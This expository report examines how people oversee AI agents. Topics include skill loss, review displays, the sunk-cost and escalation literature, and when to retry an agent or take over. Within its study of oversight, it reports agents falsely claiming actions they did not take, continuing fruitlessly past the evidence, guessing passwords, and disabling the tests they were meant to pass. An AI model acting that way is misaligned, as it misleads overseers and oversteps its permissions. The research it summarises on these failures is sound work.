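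For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI period were 0.93 times the odds before it (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but its own interval, 0.53 to 0.89, overlaps it, so both studies are compatible with a small loss. The results may also differ partly because the Norwegian doctors had given up the AI, while the Polish doctors still had it on other days and may have searched less carefully on the days without it.

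Three months also seems a short time for a doctor with decades of experience to lose the ability to recognise an adenoma. If the fall in the Polish study was real, the doctors may just have been looking less carefully, which one of the outside experts quoted by the Science Media Centre raised as a possibility. An overseer who has stopped looking carefully may recover as soon as they know that the AI is off, unlike one who has lost the skill.

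People without long experience of a task can also quickly start to put less effort into it. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 people for three randomised experiments. In the first, one group solved 12 fraction problems with an AI assistant that would give the answer on request, while the other group worked alone. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. The other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

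That comparison was unfair to the AI group. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could avoid exclusion by asking the AI. In the second experiment, they screened people beforehand, and the gap shrank: the AI group solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the other group. The difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer statistically significant. In the third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again solved fewer problems (76% against 89%) and skipped more (8% against 1%).

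How people used the assistant seems to matter. In the second experiment, people who mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between randomised groups because people chose how to use the assistant, although their scores before the experiment were similar.

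Some of the gap is probably due to the AI group's lack of practice, since the others had just worked through 11 or 12 similar problems. The sessions took about 15 minutes, nobody earned more for correct answers, and the test came immediately afterwards, so we can't tell from these experiments whether a programmer who delegates for a year will forget how to program. But the results suggest that people who have just been getting answers from an AI are somewhat more likely to give up when they have to continue alone, as an overseer must after stopping an agent.

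### Finding the way back into an agent's work

An overseer who still has the skill to do the task must catch up before taking over. This means reading the record of what the agent did, working out what it was trying to achieve at each point, and finding the first error, because later steps may depend on it.

Reading the work from the beginning to find a fault is slow. If every intermediate version survives, and a fault stays in the work once it has entered, the overseer can check the middle version first, then search the later half if that version is sound or the earlier half if it isn't. Repeating this finds the first bad step among 200 in about eight checks. Programmers use this method to find the change that broke a program. It works well when a test can separate good versions from bad ones. If the agent misunderstood the request, the overseer has to judge each version personally, which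 may take a good deal of reading.

The agent's intentions are harder to recover than its actions. A record may show that the agent opened a page and copied a price, but not that it searched for a better source and failed to find one. In the first of three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants asked the web agent Magentic-UI whether a family would save money with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of the three got the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington State, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the time.

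### Better displays of what an agent did

For their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three summaries of a finished run: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a checklist of what the answer had to satisfy, along with the assumptions the agent had made. Participants spotted 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the checklist. The tasks differed between designs, so easier tasks may explain some of the difference. But the participants' explanations suggest why a flowchart might do badly, since several accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. An agent can carry out a step of a sensible plan badly, and a summary of the plan doesn't show the mistake.

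The third study compared an improved checklist with the ordinary Magentic-UI record. Clicking on a requirement in the checklist took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with each display and had about five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the checklist and 271 seconds with the ordinary record. They judged 37 of 48 answers correctly (77%) with the checklist and 35 of 48 (73%) with the ordinary record.

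Even that small gain came from participants rejecting fewer correct answers. The published figures imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, but rejected two correct answers with the old one and none with the new one. Those who missed an error were also more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. The checklist may have contributed, because the researchers filled it in from the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the user saw a green tick.

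With 12 participants, the study could have missed a moderate improvement in accuracy. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which probably helped with both displays, but several said they wouldn't bother to do this in everyday life. A faster review is only an advantage if the overseer uses the saved time well, and someone who finishes sooner and feels surer may have less reason to check again.

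Another display did help people correct errors. In *Sidekick* (Chang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 30 people did arithmetic while an agent copied scores into a spreadsheet, with two deliberate errors in each column. Sidekick showed the agent's status in a small window that changed colour if the agent kept failing. When the user returned, it replayed the agent's actions with a spoken summary. People left an average of 1.3 errors per session with Sidekick, compared with 2.5 with an ordinary chat window and 2.3 with a window of text updates. They did no worse at the arithmetic and spent no more time watching the agent.

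Many participants credited the colours, but the window turned yellow only after more than three failed actions in a row. Two isolated wrong scores might not have changed it, so the replay may have helped more. The errors were easier to judge than those in the aquarium task because users could compare each score with a reference table. Users also knew that errors were likely and lost 12 points for each one they left in. Sidekick seems to have helped people check something they already knew how to check. It is less likely to help with errors that come from an assumption nobody thought to question.

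### Supervising several agents

Some people run several agents at once, so that one works while they attend to another. Participants in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had three tasks running at the same time, and 16 of the 31 completed attempts ended with a wrong result. The study had no comparison group doing one task at a time, so we can't tell how much divided attention contributed to the errors.

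Robotics researchers use a simple formula to estimate how many machines one person can manage:

agents per person = unattended time ÷ attention time + 1

Unattended time is how long an agent can work acceptably without the overseer, and attention time is how long the overseer then needs to spend on it. If each agent can run for 20 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the overseer can attend to four others while the first is running, for a total of five agents.

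If the overseer needs another five minutes to regain context on each return, attention time becomes ten minutes and the overseer can supervise three agents (20 ÷ 10 + 1). Supervising four would require regaining context in about 1 minute 40 seconds.

Letting agents run for longer helps less than it seems to, because the overseer has more to read afterwards. Suppose the overseer needs one minute to regain context for every four minutes an agent has worked, plus the usual five minutes of attention. If each agent runs unattended for 20 minutes, the overseer can still handle three agents. If each runs for an hour, the overseer can handle 60 ÷ (15 + 5) + 1, or four. The number never reaches five, however long the agents run, because reading the record always takes a quarter as long as producing it.

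These numbers are upper limits because they assume that the overseer is busy every minute of the day and that the agents need attention one at a time. In practice, two may need it at once, and one will have to wait. Waiting does little harm if the agent has paused, but an agent that has made an error without detecting it will carry on. Unattended time is also hard to know in advance. An overseer may assume it lasts until the agent next asks for something, when in fact the work went wrong several minutes after it began.

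## Why do people persist with a failing course of action?

An overseer may notice a fault, understand it, have time to stop the agent and still let it carry on. One possible reason is escalation of commitment, in which people keep investing in a failing course of action because of what they have already invested or decided. Money, time or effort that cannot be recovered is called a sunk cost. Psychologists have studied escalation since the 1970s, mostly by asking people to run imaginary companies and seeing whether they keep investing in failing courses of action.

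### When is it right to carry on?

The standard answer in economics is to ignore sunk costs and compare what each option will bring from now on. Continuing is the right choice if

*p* × *B* − *C* > *A*

where *p* is the chance that the work will succeed, *B* is the benefit if it does, *C* is the cost still to come, and *A* is the net value of the best alternative. If the only alternative is to give up, *A* is usually zero.

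Suppose an agent has spent three hours on a booking page that would be worth $300 if it worked. Finishing it would cost another $60 and has a 40% chance of working, so continuing is worth 0.4 × 300 − 60, or $60. Starting again with clearer instructions would cost $90 and has an 80% chance of working, so it is worth $150. Neither value depends on the three hours already spent. The overseer should start again, even though continuing is better than giving up.

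The three hours already spent can still affect the estimated costs of continuing and starting again. If the agent was supposed to finish in one hour but has already taken three, the overseer should be more doubtful about the $60 estimate for continuing. If those three hours produced code that a new attempt could reuse, starting again may cost less than $90. But if the overseer got nothing useful and learned nothing from the hours spent, they should ignore them.

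### Staw's investment experiment

Staw's *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976) started this research. Staw asked 240 business students to imagine that they ran the finances of a company with falling income. Half of them chose which of two divisions, consumer or industrial products, would receive $10 million for development. The others read that somebody else had made that choice. All the students then saw five years of results, in which the chosen division had either recovered or kept losing money. Finally, they divided another $20 million between the two divisions.

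Students who had picked a division that then failed gave it about $13 million on average. In the other three groups, the chosen division received between about $8 million and $9.5 million. A failing division may need more money, so giving it more is not obviously a mistake. But the students who had not made the first choice saw the same bad results and gave about $3.5 million less. Staw attributed the difference to self-justification, meaning that people invest more to show themselves or others that they were right the first time.

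The result has not been easy to repeat. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in the *Economics and Business Review*, ran the experiment in Polish with 365 people. Participants gave somewhat more to divisions that had done well, but who had made the first choice had no detectable effect. However, the experiment left out Staw's step of asking the responsible students to justify their choice in writing, which may have made those students more attached to it.

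In *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, Singer and Singer (1986) repeated the condition in which people were responsible for a bad choice and observed no escalation. A preregistered replication, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw. Responsibility may well matter in some settings, but the effect is less reliable than the original experiment's fame suggests.

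### Does money already spent make people continue?

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, looked at past spending instead of responsibility. In their best-known question, the president of an airline has spent $10 million on a plane that radar cannot detect. When the project is 90% complete, a rival starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 students, 41 (85%) would spend the last 10% of the budget to finish. Another group read that work on the plane had not started and that an employee had suggested spending $1 million on it. In that group, 10 of 60 (17%) agreed to spend it.

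However, the two groups were buying different things. In the first story, $1 million finishes a $10 million plane, while in the second it has to pay for a whole plane. Arkes and Blumer noticed this problem and ran another version in which the new plane would cost $10 million. Again, 10 of 60 people agreed to fund it, but this group was asked to spend ten times as much as the group that only had to finish a plane.

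That difference can change whether it makes sense to invest. When Arkes and Blumer asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially, the average estimate was 41% if it was nearly finished and 34% if nobody had started it. At 41%, spending $1 million to finish the plane is worthwhile if success would bring in more than about $2.4 million. At 34%, spending $10 million is worthwhile only if success would bring in more than about $29 million. Someone who expected $5 million from success could sensibly finish the first plane and refuse to start the second. Probably few students made such a calculation, since the rival's plane was better in every way. Still, the gap between 85% and 17% probably exaggerates the effect of sunk costs.

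Their field experiment avoids this problem. Arkes and Blumer randomly assigned people buying season tickets at a university theatre to pay the full $15 or receive a discount of $2 or $7. Once they had the tickets, everyone faced the same choice of whether to spend an evening at a play. Over the first five plays, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, compared with 3.3 in each discount group. The groups did not differ significantly over the last five plays. The study included only 54 people, and the early difference barely passed a lenient statistical test. It is also odd that the $7 discount had no more effect than the $2 one.

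Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 results from studies of this kind and found an average effect of 0.50 standard deviations. For decisions about putting more money into a project, which are closest to Staw's, the average was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.61). If responses follow a normal curve, this means that the average person with a larger sunk cost is keener to continue than 67% of people with a smaller one or none. The other main meta-analysis, by Sleesman and colleagues (2012), drew on more than 160 studies of escalation and also found that people who had already spent more were more likely to persist.

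The results vary a lot around this average. Most of the studies that Roth and colleagues combined used hypothetical scenarios, and some experiments with real decisions found no effect. In Friedman and colleagues' computer treasure hunt, players paid to sail to an island and then decided how long to keep digging. The cost of the voyage hardly affected their decisions. According to Białek and colleagues, Negrini and colleagues found the usual effect when people responded to hypothetical scenarios and the opposite effect when the same people made real choices.

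Knowing about sunk costs may not help much. Arkes and Blumer had an economics teacher give one of their questions in class to students who had covered the concept that term. These students did no better than psychology students who had never taken economics.

It is also uncertain whether the effect extends to the effort of writing instructions and following the agent's work, which is often an overseer's main investment. Roth and colleagues left out studies of time and effort unless the researchers had given them a monetary value. Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier experiment in which people seemed to stick with a choice that had taken more mental work, but a series of direct replications did not find the effect.

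### Five explanations

People can persist even when they have no decision of their own to justify, so self-justification cannot be the full explanation. Arkes and Blumer rewrote the story of the plane so that it was about a company called Acme and the reader had no role. In this version, 37 of 58 people (64%) thought that Acme should finish the plane, while 2 of 37 (5%) thought it should start one. More people (85%) would finish the plane as president of the company, so personal involvement may also contribute.

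Whyte (1993) tested whether escalation requires self-justification, and found that sunk costs led to escalation even when people were not responsible for them. Gunia, Sivanathan and Galinsky (2009), in *Vicarious Entrapment*, reported that people also put more into someone else's failing project if they felt a psychological connection with that person. People also don't seem to protect an earlier decision by avoiding bad news. In three experiments, Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012) found no bias in the information people looked for after their first choice turned out badly. They may instead interpret the same evidence more hopefully than others do, as the estimates of 41% and 34% for the plane suggest.

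Another explanation comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory. Each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost a lot will take a gamble that they would otherwise refuse. Suppose that the pain of a loss and the pleasure of a gain both equal the square root of the amount in millions. A company has lost $9 million on a project and can spend another $7 million for a 40% chance of getting back $16 million. This is a bad gamble, because it returns $6.4 million on average. A company with no earlier losses would refuse it, since the expected pain of losing $7 million (1.6) exceeds the expected pleasure of gaining $9 million (1.2). But the company that has already lost $9 million feels 3 units of pain if it quits and an average of 2.4 if it gambles, because it has a 40% chance of recovering everything, so it takes the gamble.

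- If the manager quits, the loss of $9 million feels like −3.
- If the manager continues, there is a 40% chance of breaking even and a 60% chance of losing $16 million, which feels like −4. The average is −2.4, so continuing feels better than quitting.
- A newcomer who does not count the old loss sees a 40% chance of gaining $9 million and a 60% chance of losing $7 million. The average is about −0.4. Doing nothing scores 0, so the newcomer refuses.

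Arkes and Blumer mention a possible example from the racetrack, where long shots are most popular in the last race of the day, when many bettors are behind. Morgan and Hansen (2006), in *Escalating Commitment To Failing Financial Decisions*, compared prospect theory with self-justification after removing differences in how the choices were worded, and found that prospect theory predicted escalation better. But its explanation depends on people still counting the earlier loss, and the theory doesn't predict when they will stop.

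People may also continue because they are nearly finished. In most of the scenarios, a company that has spent 90% of its budget has also done 90% of the work, so the experiment can't show which of the two matters. When Conlon and Garland varied them separately in 1993, willingness to continue depended on how close the project was to completion, and the amount already spent had little effect. Being close to the end is often a good reason to go on, because the remaining cost is small, but not when the finished product will be worthless or the last 10% of the work turns out to take half the time.

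Arkes and Blumer thought that people persist mainly because they want to avoid being wasteful. They asked students to imagine buying a frozen dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5 for a friend, who cancels after both are cooked, so that one has to be thrown away. Of the 89 who answered, 66 had no preference, 21 would eat the $5 dinner, and only 2 would eat the $3 one. The other explanations do not easily explain this result, because nobody has a failing decision to defend and neither dinner offers a chance to win the money back.

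The same reluctance can make people turn down a good investment. In another scenario, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's excellent press for $10,000. About 77% of people would buy it if the company had just spent $200,000 on trucks, but only 53% if it had just spent that amount on a press of its own. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a recent replication of three 1996 studies by Arkes, succeeded for two of them. In one of these two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

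Finally, other people may reward persistence. In *Staying the Course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021) used a story much like that of the plane. They told 602 observers that another participant had chosen either to finish the inferior product or to stop. Each observer then received a small bonus and could send some of it to that participant. The researchers would triple the amount sent, and the participant could send part of it back. Observers sent 60% of their bonus to people who had persisted and 47% to people who had stopped.

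This trust was partly justified. In another experiment, people who chose to persist returned 35% of the money, while those who stopped returned 31%. People also seem to be rewarded for honouring an earlier investment, not just for being willing to spend. Umphres (2020), in *Essays on Judgment and Decision Making*, found that people rated decision makers who continued after an investment as more competent, warm and confident, but that the pattern reversed when there was no earlier investment.

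It is less clear that people persist in order to earn this trust. Dorison and colleagues told some participants that an observer would see their choice and others that it would stay private, and both groups persisted equally often. The researchers suggest that people may have absorbed the expectation to persist so thoroughly that they follow it even when alone. It is also possible that reputation has little to do with the decision at the time. Reputation would matter most in a workplace, where an employee who stops an expensive agent run may have to explain the bill to a manager.

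### Pilots who continue an approach

Air accident investigators describe a similar failure, called plan continuation, in which a crew carries on with its original plan although conditions have changed. In June 1999, an American Airlines flight approached Little Rock, Arkansas, more than two hours late and with thunderstorms moving in. Controllers repeatedly reported gusting wind, wind shear, heavy rain and falling visibility. The crew changed runways and continued. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway, and 11 people died. According to the NTSB, the probable causes were that the crew failed to abandon the approach when severe thunderstorms reached the airport area, and failed to make sure that the spoilers, wing panels that help slow the aircraft, had extended after landing.

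Rhoda and Pawlak of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory (1999) compared flight paths with weather radar around Dallas and found that pilots flew through the storm in about two-thirds of nearly 2,000 encounters. They were more likely to do so when they were close to the airport, running late or following another aircraft. Being close to the airport is similar to being close to completion in the investment experiments. But pilots near the runway also have less room to fly around a storm, and the safe passage of the aircraft ahead is some evidence, though weak, that the route is safe.

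In the investment experiments, Staw gave people the results and asked them to decide. Nobody stops a flight crew halfway through a landing approach to ask whether they would choose it if they were starting now. The crew can continue without making a new decision, but to abandon the approach they have to make one when they are busiest.

When conditions worsen gradually, people can easily miss the moment to change course. Suppose a crew would refuse to land in a 35-knot crosswind if they heard about it at the start. Instead, they hear 15 knots, then 20, 25, 30 and 35. If they compare each report with the previous one, the wind is only 5 knots worse each time, so the situation never seems to have changed. They would notice the problem only by comparing the latest report with the first one or with a fixed limit.

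Airlines do set limits of this kind. Crews must usually abandon an approach if the aircraft is not at the right speed, height and position by a certain point. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation has found that crews continue about 97% of the approaches that fall outside these limits. Most of these approaches end in a safe landing, which gives crews little reason to change.

A crew can therefore persist without caring about sunk costs. If they never realise that conditions have passed the acceptable limit, they have failed to notice the problem or judge it correctly, and have not reached the point of deciding whether to intervene. The same applies to an overseer who grants an agent ten more minutes six times but might have refused a single request for an hour.

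### When persistence makes sense

Some persistence that looks like a response to sunk costs is sensible. Arkes and Blumer discuss an objection by Northcraft and Wolf, who pointed out that someone who has waited a long time for a bus may be right to keep waiting, because the bus is probably closer. If buses come every 20 minutes, a traveller who has waited 15 minutes will wait at most five more, even without knowing when the last bus left.

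Now suppose there was also a 10% chance from the start that the company had cancelled the service. The chance that no bus is coming rises to 31% after 15 minutes and 69% after 19. As the wait gets longer, the bus is due sooner if it is coming at all, but it is less likely to be coming. The traveller should consider both facts, and there may be no obvious time to call a taxi. Someone waiting for a slow agent has much the same problem.

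Continuing can also be worthwhile because it keeps an option open. A manager who cancels a project may lose the team and its knowledge, so restarting would cost more than pausing to learn whether the problem can be fixed. Desai and Chulkov's *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, a review of theories about computing projects that exceed their time and budget, therefore models rational and irrational escalation separately. Reputation can also make persistence rational for an individual. If people entrust more money to those who persist, an employee may gain from continuing a project even when the company loses from it.

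These objections do not apply equally to every experiment. In the theatre experiment, nobody had to worry about restarting a project, and people could not infer the quality of the next play from the ticket price. The objections apply more to the accounts of failed projects and wars often used to illustrate escalation, where an outsider knows an outcome that the people involved did not know at the time.

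People also give up too soon, but most of these studies were unlikely to reveal it. If a scenario makes it plain that the project is failing, only continuing can be a mistake. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester (2026) therefore distinguish between two errors, persisting with a failing project and abandoning a promising one. In two experiments with innovation managers, earlier failures of these two kinds had different effects on how strongly the managers later escalated their commitment.

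Heath's research in the 1990s suggests that people can quit early because they set a mental budget for a project and become less willing to invest once they have exceeded it, even if a little more money would bring a good return. An overseer who stops an agent at its $20 limit, when another $1 would very probably finish a job worth $100, is also basing the decision on past spending.

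## Do people persist too long with a failing AI agent?

Nobody seems to have tested this directly. An experiment would have to let people choose between prompting the agent again and doing the work themselves, and the researchers would have to know how likely the next prompt was to succeed. Kumar and colleagues watched developers use a coding agent. In their pilot sessions, some people stopped using the agent altogether once they had started editing by hand. The researchers then told the other participants to try to use the agent for everything and make only small changes themselves, so the main study can't show when people would have taken over.

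Usage logs don't show whether people persist too long either. In the sessions that Tang and colleagues analysed, developers rarely took over, but the agent usually fixed the problem once they objected, so asking it to try again was often reasonable.

### When is another attempt worthwhile?

Suppose another attempt by the agent takes 20 minutes and doing the job by hand takes 60. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the agent needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time to success is

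20 ÷ *p* minutes

If *p* is 20%, retrying takes 100 minutes on average, and the overseer should take over. If it is 50%, retrying takes 40 minutes, and the overseer should retry. The two options are equally good when *p* is one in three.

Three hours already spent on the task don't change either answer, except as evidence about *p*. Three hours is enough time for nine failed attempts. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all nine would fail only about once in 500 times, so an overseer who believed in the 50% should now doubt it. An overseer who started with no idea of *p* (a uniform prior) would estimate the chance of success at 1/2 before the first attempt, 1/3 after one failure and 1/4 after two. They should let the agent try once, could either let it retry or take over after one failure, and should take over after two.

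This calculation weights every minute equally, but an overseer can do other work while the agent runs. If each attempt needs only five minutes of attention, a 20% chance of success means 25 minutes of attention on average, spread over 100 minutes. Unless the result is urgent, that may well be better than an hour of work by hand, so someone who seems to persist too long may just be saving effort.

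The next prompt can also be better than the last. If the overseer spends five minutes writing clearer instructions and this raises the chance of success from 20% to 50%, the expected total is 45 minutes, which is less than doing the job by hand would take.

But failed attempts can also make takeover harder. Suppose they leave the code so messy that finishing by hand would now take 120 minutes. Retrying at 20% is then the better choice, because it takes 100 minutes. An overseer could choose sensibly from that point on and still end up much worse off than if they had taken over at the start. They can avoid this if they have saved a version of the code from before the failed attempts.

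### Is it easier to give up on an agent's work than on your own?

If people persist partly to justify their own decisions, they might persist less after delegating a task, because the agent made many of the decisions. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (Doerflinger, Martiny-Huenger and Gollwitzer, 2023) tested a similar idea in three experiments using a simplified poker game and real money.

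In one of them, 49 people saw their own cards, the computer's cards and three of five shared cards. A player could pay 50 points to reveal the fourth shared card, then another 100 to reveal the fifth and compare hands. A win paid 300 points, so the final payment was worthwhile if the chance of losing was below two in three. In a third of the rounds, players made the first decision themselves. In the rest, one of two computer advisers, Random or Maximize, made it for them. Random paid half the time, whatever the cards, while Maximize paid only when the player was more likely to win or tie than to lose.

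Players always made the final decision. At the same odds, they were most likely to pay again when they had made the first decision themselves, less likely when Maximize had made it, and least likely when Random had. An online experiment with 80 people found the same order. Another, with 51 people, in which the computer's decisions were all random, also found that people reinvested more after their own choices.

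In the rounds they played from the start, people reached the final decision only with hands they had chosen to back, so they may simply have liked those hands more. The researchers had asked beforehand which hands each person would back, and the difference remained after adjusting for the answers. But a yes-or-no answer measures preference only roughly, so preference may still explain some of the difference.

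If the result carries over to AI agents, an overseer should find it easier to abandon an agent's failing work than their own. They may also abandon good work, since players in all conditions sometimes quit when they should have continued, and did so more often when an adviser had made the first decision.

However, an overseer's position differs somewhat from that of someone following Maximize. The overseer chose to use the agent, wrote its instructions, and may have told a manager that it would work. Overseers also rarely know how likely the agent is to succeed. Doerflinger and colleagues note that Negrini and colleagues found no effect of responsibility in an experiment with real money, and suggest that this was because people knew neither the cost nor the chance of success when they first invested. Overseers are often similarly uncertain when they write their first prompt.

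### Why send another prompt?

Delegation also makes it easy to continue. Another prompt may take only a sentence, and *Alignment has a Fantasia Problem* (2026) suggests that people with a subscription feel that extra prompts are free because they have already paid. Taking over is harder, because the person has to learn what the agent has built and then do the hard part alone. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had just been getting answers from an AI were more likely to give up, so some overseers may avoid taking over or give up soon after they start. Time spent waiting for the agent may also feel like an investment, though nobody has shown that this makes overseers persist.

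Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, 2026) collected first-hand accounts from 43 software students at the University of Victoria who used AI throughout a semester-long team project. Some had never used the project's programming language, and several described getting stuck in code they couldn't follow. One student would fix an error, get a new one, and not know "if I'm stepping further or closer to my end goal".

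When students got stuck, they often turned to more AI. One student who was short of time tried a different model, which gave similar answers. The same student described an earlier problem that "just kept spiraling" until it was bigger than the team's original one. For another student, switching worked. The first model had repeatedly explained the fault and applied a fix, "and it was just wrong every time", but the new one found the cause immediately. After a single success like that, someone could come to believe that one more try is worthwhile, even if it usually isn't.

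The account closest to escalation came from a student who called relying on AI a "slippery slope" and said that once parts of the project were already bad, "you're just gonna keep going". Most of the others talked about deadlines and missing knowledge rather than the effort they had already put in. A student who can't write the database code can't choose to spend 60 minutes writing it instead of prompting again. Continuing may then be the best choice, although a teacher or a more experienced teammate might offer a better one.

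Some students did regain control. After the teaching team relaxed the deadlines, one relied on AI less and had time to "do a bit of research about things". Others started a new chat when the AI went off track, or made it work in small steps that they could test. The researchers did not count how many students responded in each way, and the course had encouraged everyone to use AI, so we can't estimate from these accounts how common persistence is.

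### Misleading reports of progress

An overseer deciding whether to retry needs an estimate of *p*, and much of their information comes from the agent. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected users' complaints about agents they had delegated work to. In one, an agent reported updating 15 files, but the user later found that it had left one unchanged. False reports of actions the agent had not taken made up 10.3% of the 6,623 failures in the collection.

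That figure comes from Reddit posts, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. The researchers started with 163,487 posts in eight communities and had a language model pick out those that described a failure, which left 4,367. People are more likely to post about something that annoyed them, and they can't complain about a false report they believed. When two of the researchers checked 95 posts by hand, the model's labels were usually right, but it had missed about a third of the failures.

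A confident report can be misleading even if the agent is sometimes right. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of succeeding on its next attempt. It announces that it has found the cause before 90% of the attempts that succeed, but also before 80% of those that fail. After hearing the announcement, the overseer should raise the estimate from 20% to only about 22%:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 0.22

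In the earlier example, this is still well below the one-in-three chance of success that would justify a retry. An overseer who believes the announcement might put the chance at 50% and try again. After several such announcements, the overseer can compare them with the results, which is better evidence than how sure the agent sounds.

### Agents that continue after the evidence says stop

An agent may also keep trying when it has no chance of success. The largest category of failure in the Reddit posts, at 15.4%, was agents that ran on without making progress. One user described an agent that apologised 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times. In a separate survey of 73 experienced users, 11 of the 17 people asked about this failure had encountered it. Mittal and colleagues found little research on this failure, and none that studied agents working on a user's behalf.

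*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how long agents keep working on software repair tasks when they need outside help. The researchers took tasks that an agent could solve and added obstacles, such as a source folder that the agent had no permission to change. Some obstacles needed outside help. By the researchers' rules, agents had enough evidence to realise this after about 7.5 steps on average, but they then made another 38.9 tool calls. In 34% of these runs, they used up the whole budget of 80 steps. Giving agents a tool for handing the problem to a person cut this to 6.7%, though it also led to a few unnecessary hand-offs.

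Of the eight models, the two GPT-5.6 models never used up the budget, while Kimi K2.5 usually did. Some agents tried to guess passwords or disabled the tests they were supposed to pass. Every unsafe request the researchers detected came after the agent had enough evidence to stop.

If the agent can't write to the folder, *p* is zero and another prompt telling it to try harder won't help, even though a log full of new commands can look like progress to the overseer. The overseer may not need to take over the whole repair, because they might be able to restore access in a minute and let the agent finish.

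### Do language models escalate too?

Agents learned from human writing, so they might persist for the same reasons people do. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) gave Staw's investment task to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model gave a failing division an average of $4.65 million of the next $20 million when it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million when a predecessor had chosen it. Staw's students gave about $13 million to a failing division they had chosen themselves, so the model did not repeat the human pattern.

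The model behaved differently in another version, which put its character under pressure. It played a finance executive who had championed a failing division for over 20 years, was getting divorced and had a child's tuition to pay. On average, it gave the division 69% of a $50 million budget. But the executive also owned stock options tied to that division, so the model may have been acting out the character's financial interests. The researchers did not run the same story without the pressures for comparison.

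They reported even more escalation when two copies of the model decided together as equals (99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one was in charge). These figures may be unreliable, because the averages for the two groups imply an overall average of about 73%, but the paper gives 49%.

Newer tests of AI models have mixed results. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B under any condition, compared with an effect of about 35 percentage points in people. The scenarios made clear that continuing had poor prospects, which probably made the right answer easy. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) used a game in which players sometimes do better by abandoning their current goal. GPT-5 persisted more than people did, while another model, Centaur, switched too often.

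Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, used a task closer to an agent's actual work. They gave nine models a question to research and a record of ten earlier searches. The searches had followed a dead end in one version and covered unrelated documents in the other, with records of equal length. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to the route that led to the answer after the dead-end searches than after the unrelated ones. The drop was 4 to 17 percentage points for seven of them and 63.5 for Qwen3-Next.

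Describing the earlier work as the model's own or as another assistant's made no detectable difference. This suggests that the record of the dead end influenced the models, rather than a tendency to defend their own decisions. If coding agents behave similarly, another prompt in the same session is not an independent attempt and may be less likely to succeed than one in a new session. The students who started a new chat when the AI went off track may have been right to do so.

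### Do people give up on AI too soon?

There is also a long-standing claim that people abandon algorithms too readily. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people stopped using simple algorithms after seeing even minor mistakes, and judged the algorithms more harshly than they judged human advisers. Psychologists call this algorithm aversion.

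In one experiment, 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. Errors on easy diagrams did not discourage people significantly more than errors on hard ones.

If participants expected the success rate they had just seen, and cared only about the average payoff, the tool was worth 45, 35 and 25 cents to the three groups. All three groups bid less than that, perhaps because they distrusted the tool too much. But they may also have reasonably expected to do worse than in the demonstration, because they had to write their own prompts, and some may have disliked the risk. Between the first and third groups, the tool's value fell by 20 cents but bids fell by only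 6, so people may have reacted too little to the additional errors. Every group saw at least one error, so the experiment can't show how much the first error reduces trust.

People could both persist too long with an agent and give up on it too soon. They might spend three hours prompting it to do a one-hour job, then refuse to use it the next day for something it does well. Mittal and colleagues surveyed experienced users and found that those who had encountered a failure were more willing to delegate again than those who had only imagined it. But the survey recruited frequent users, so it was unlikely to include people who had given up on agents after a bad experience.

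## Do approval prompts catch harmful actions?

An overseer who doesn't know how far to trust an agent can require it to ask before acting. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's user guide *Permission modes*.

An approval prompt makes the agent wait for an answer, so users can refuse a harmful action before it happens. This may make prompts safer than watching a log, but a prompt protects users only if they read the request and recognise the danger.

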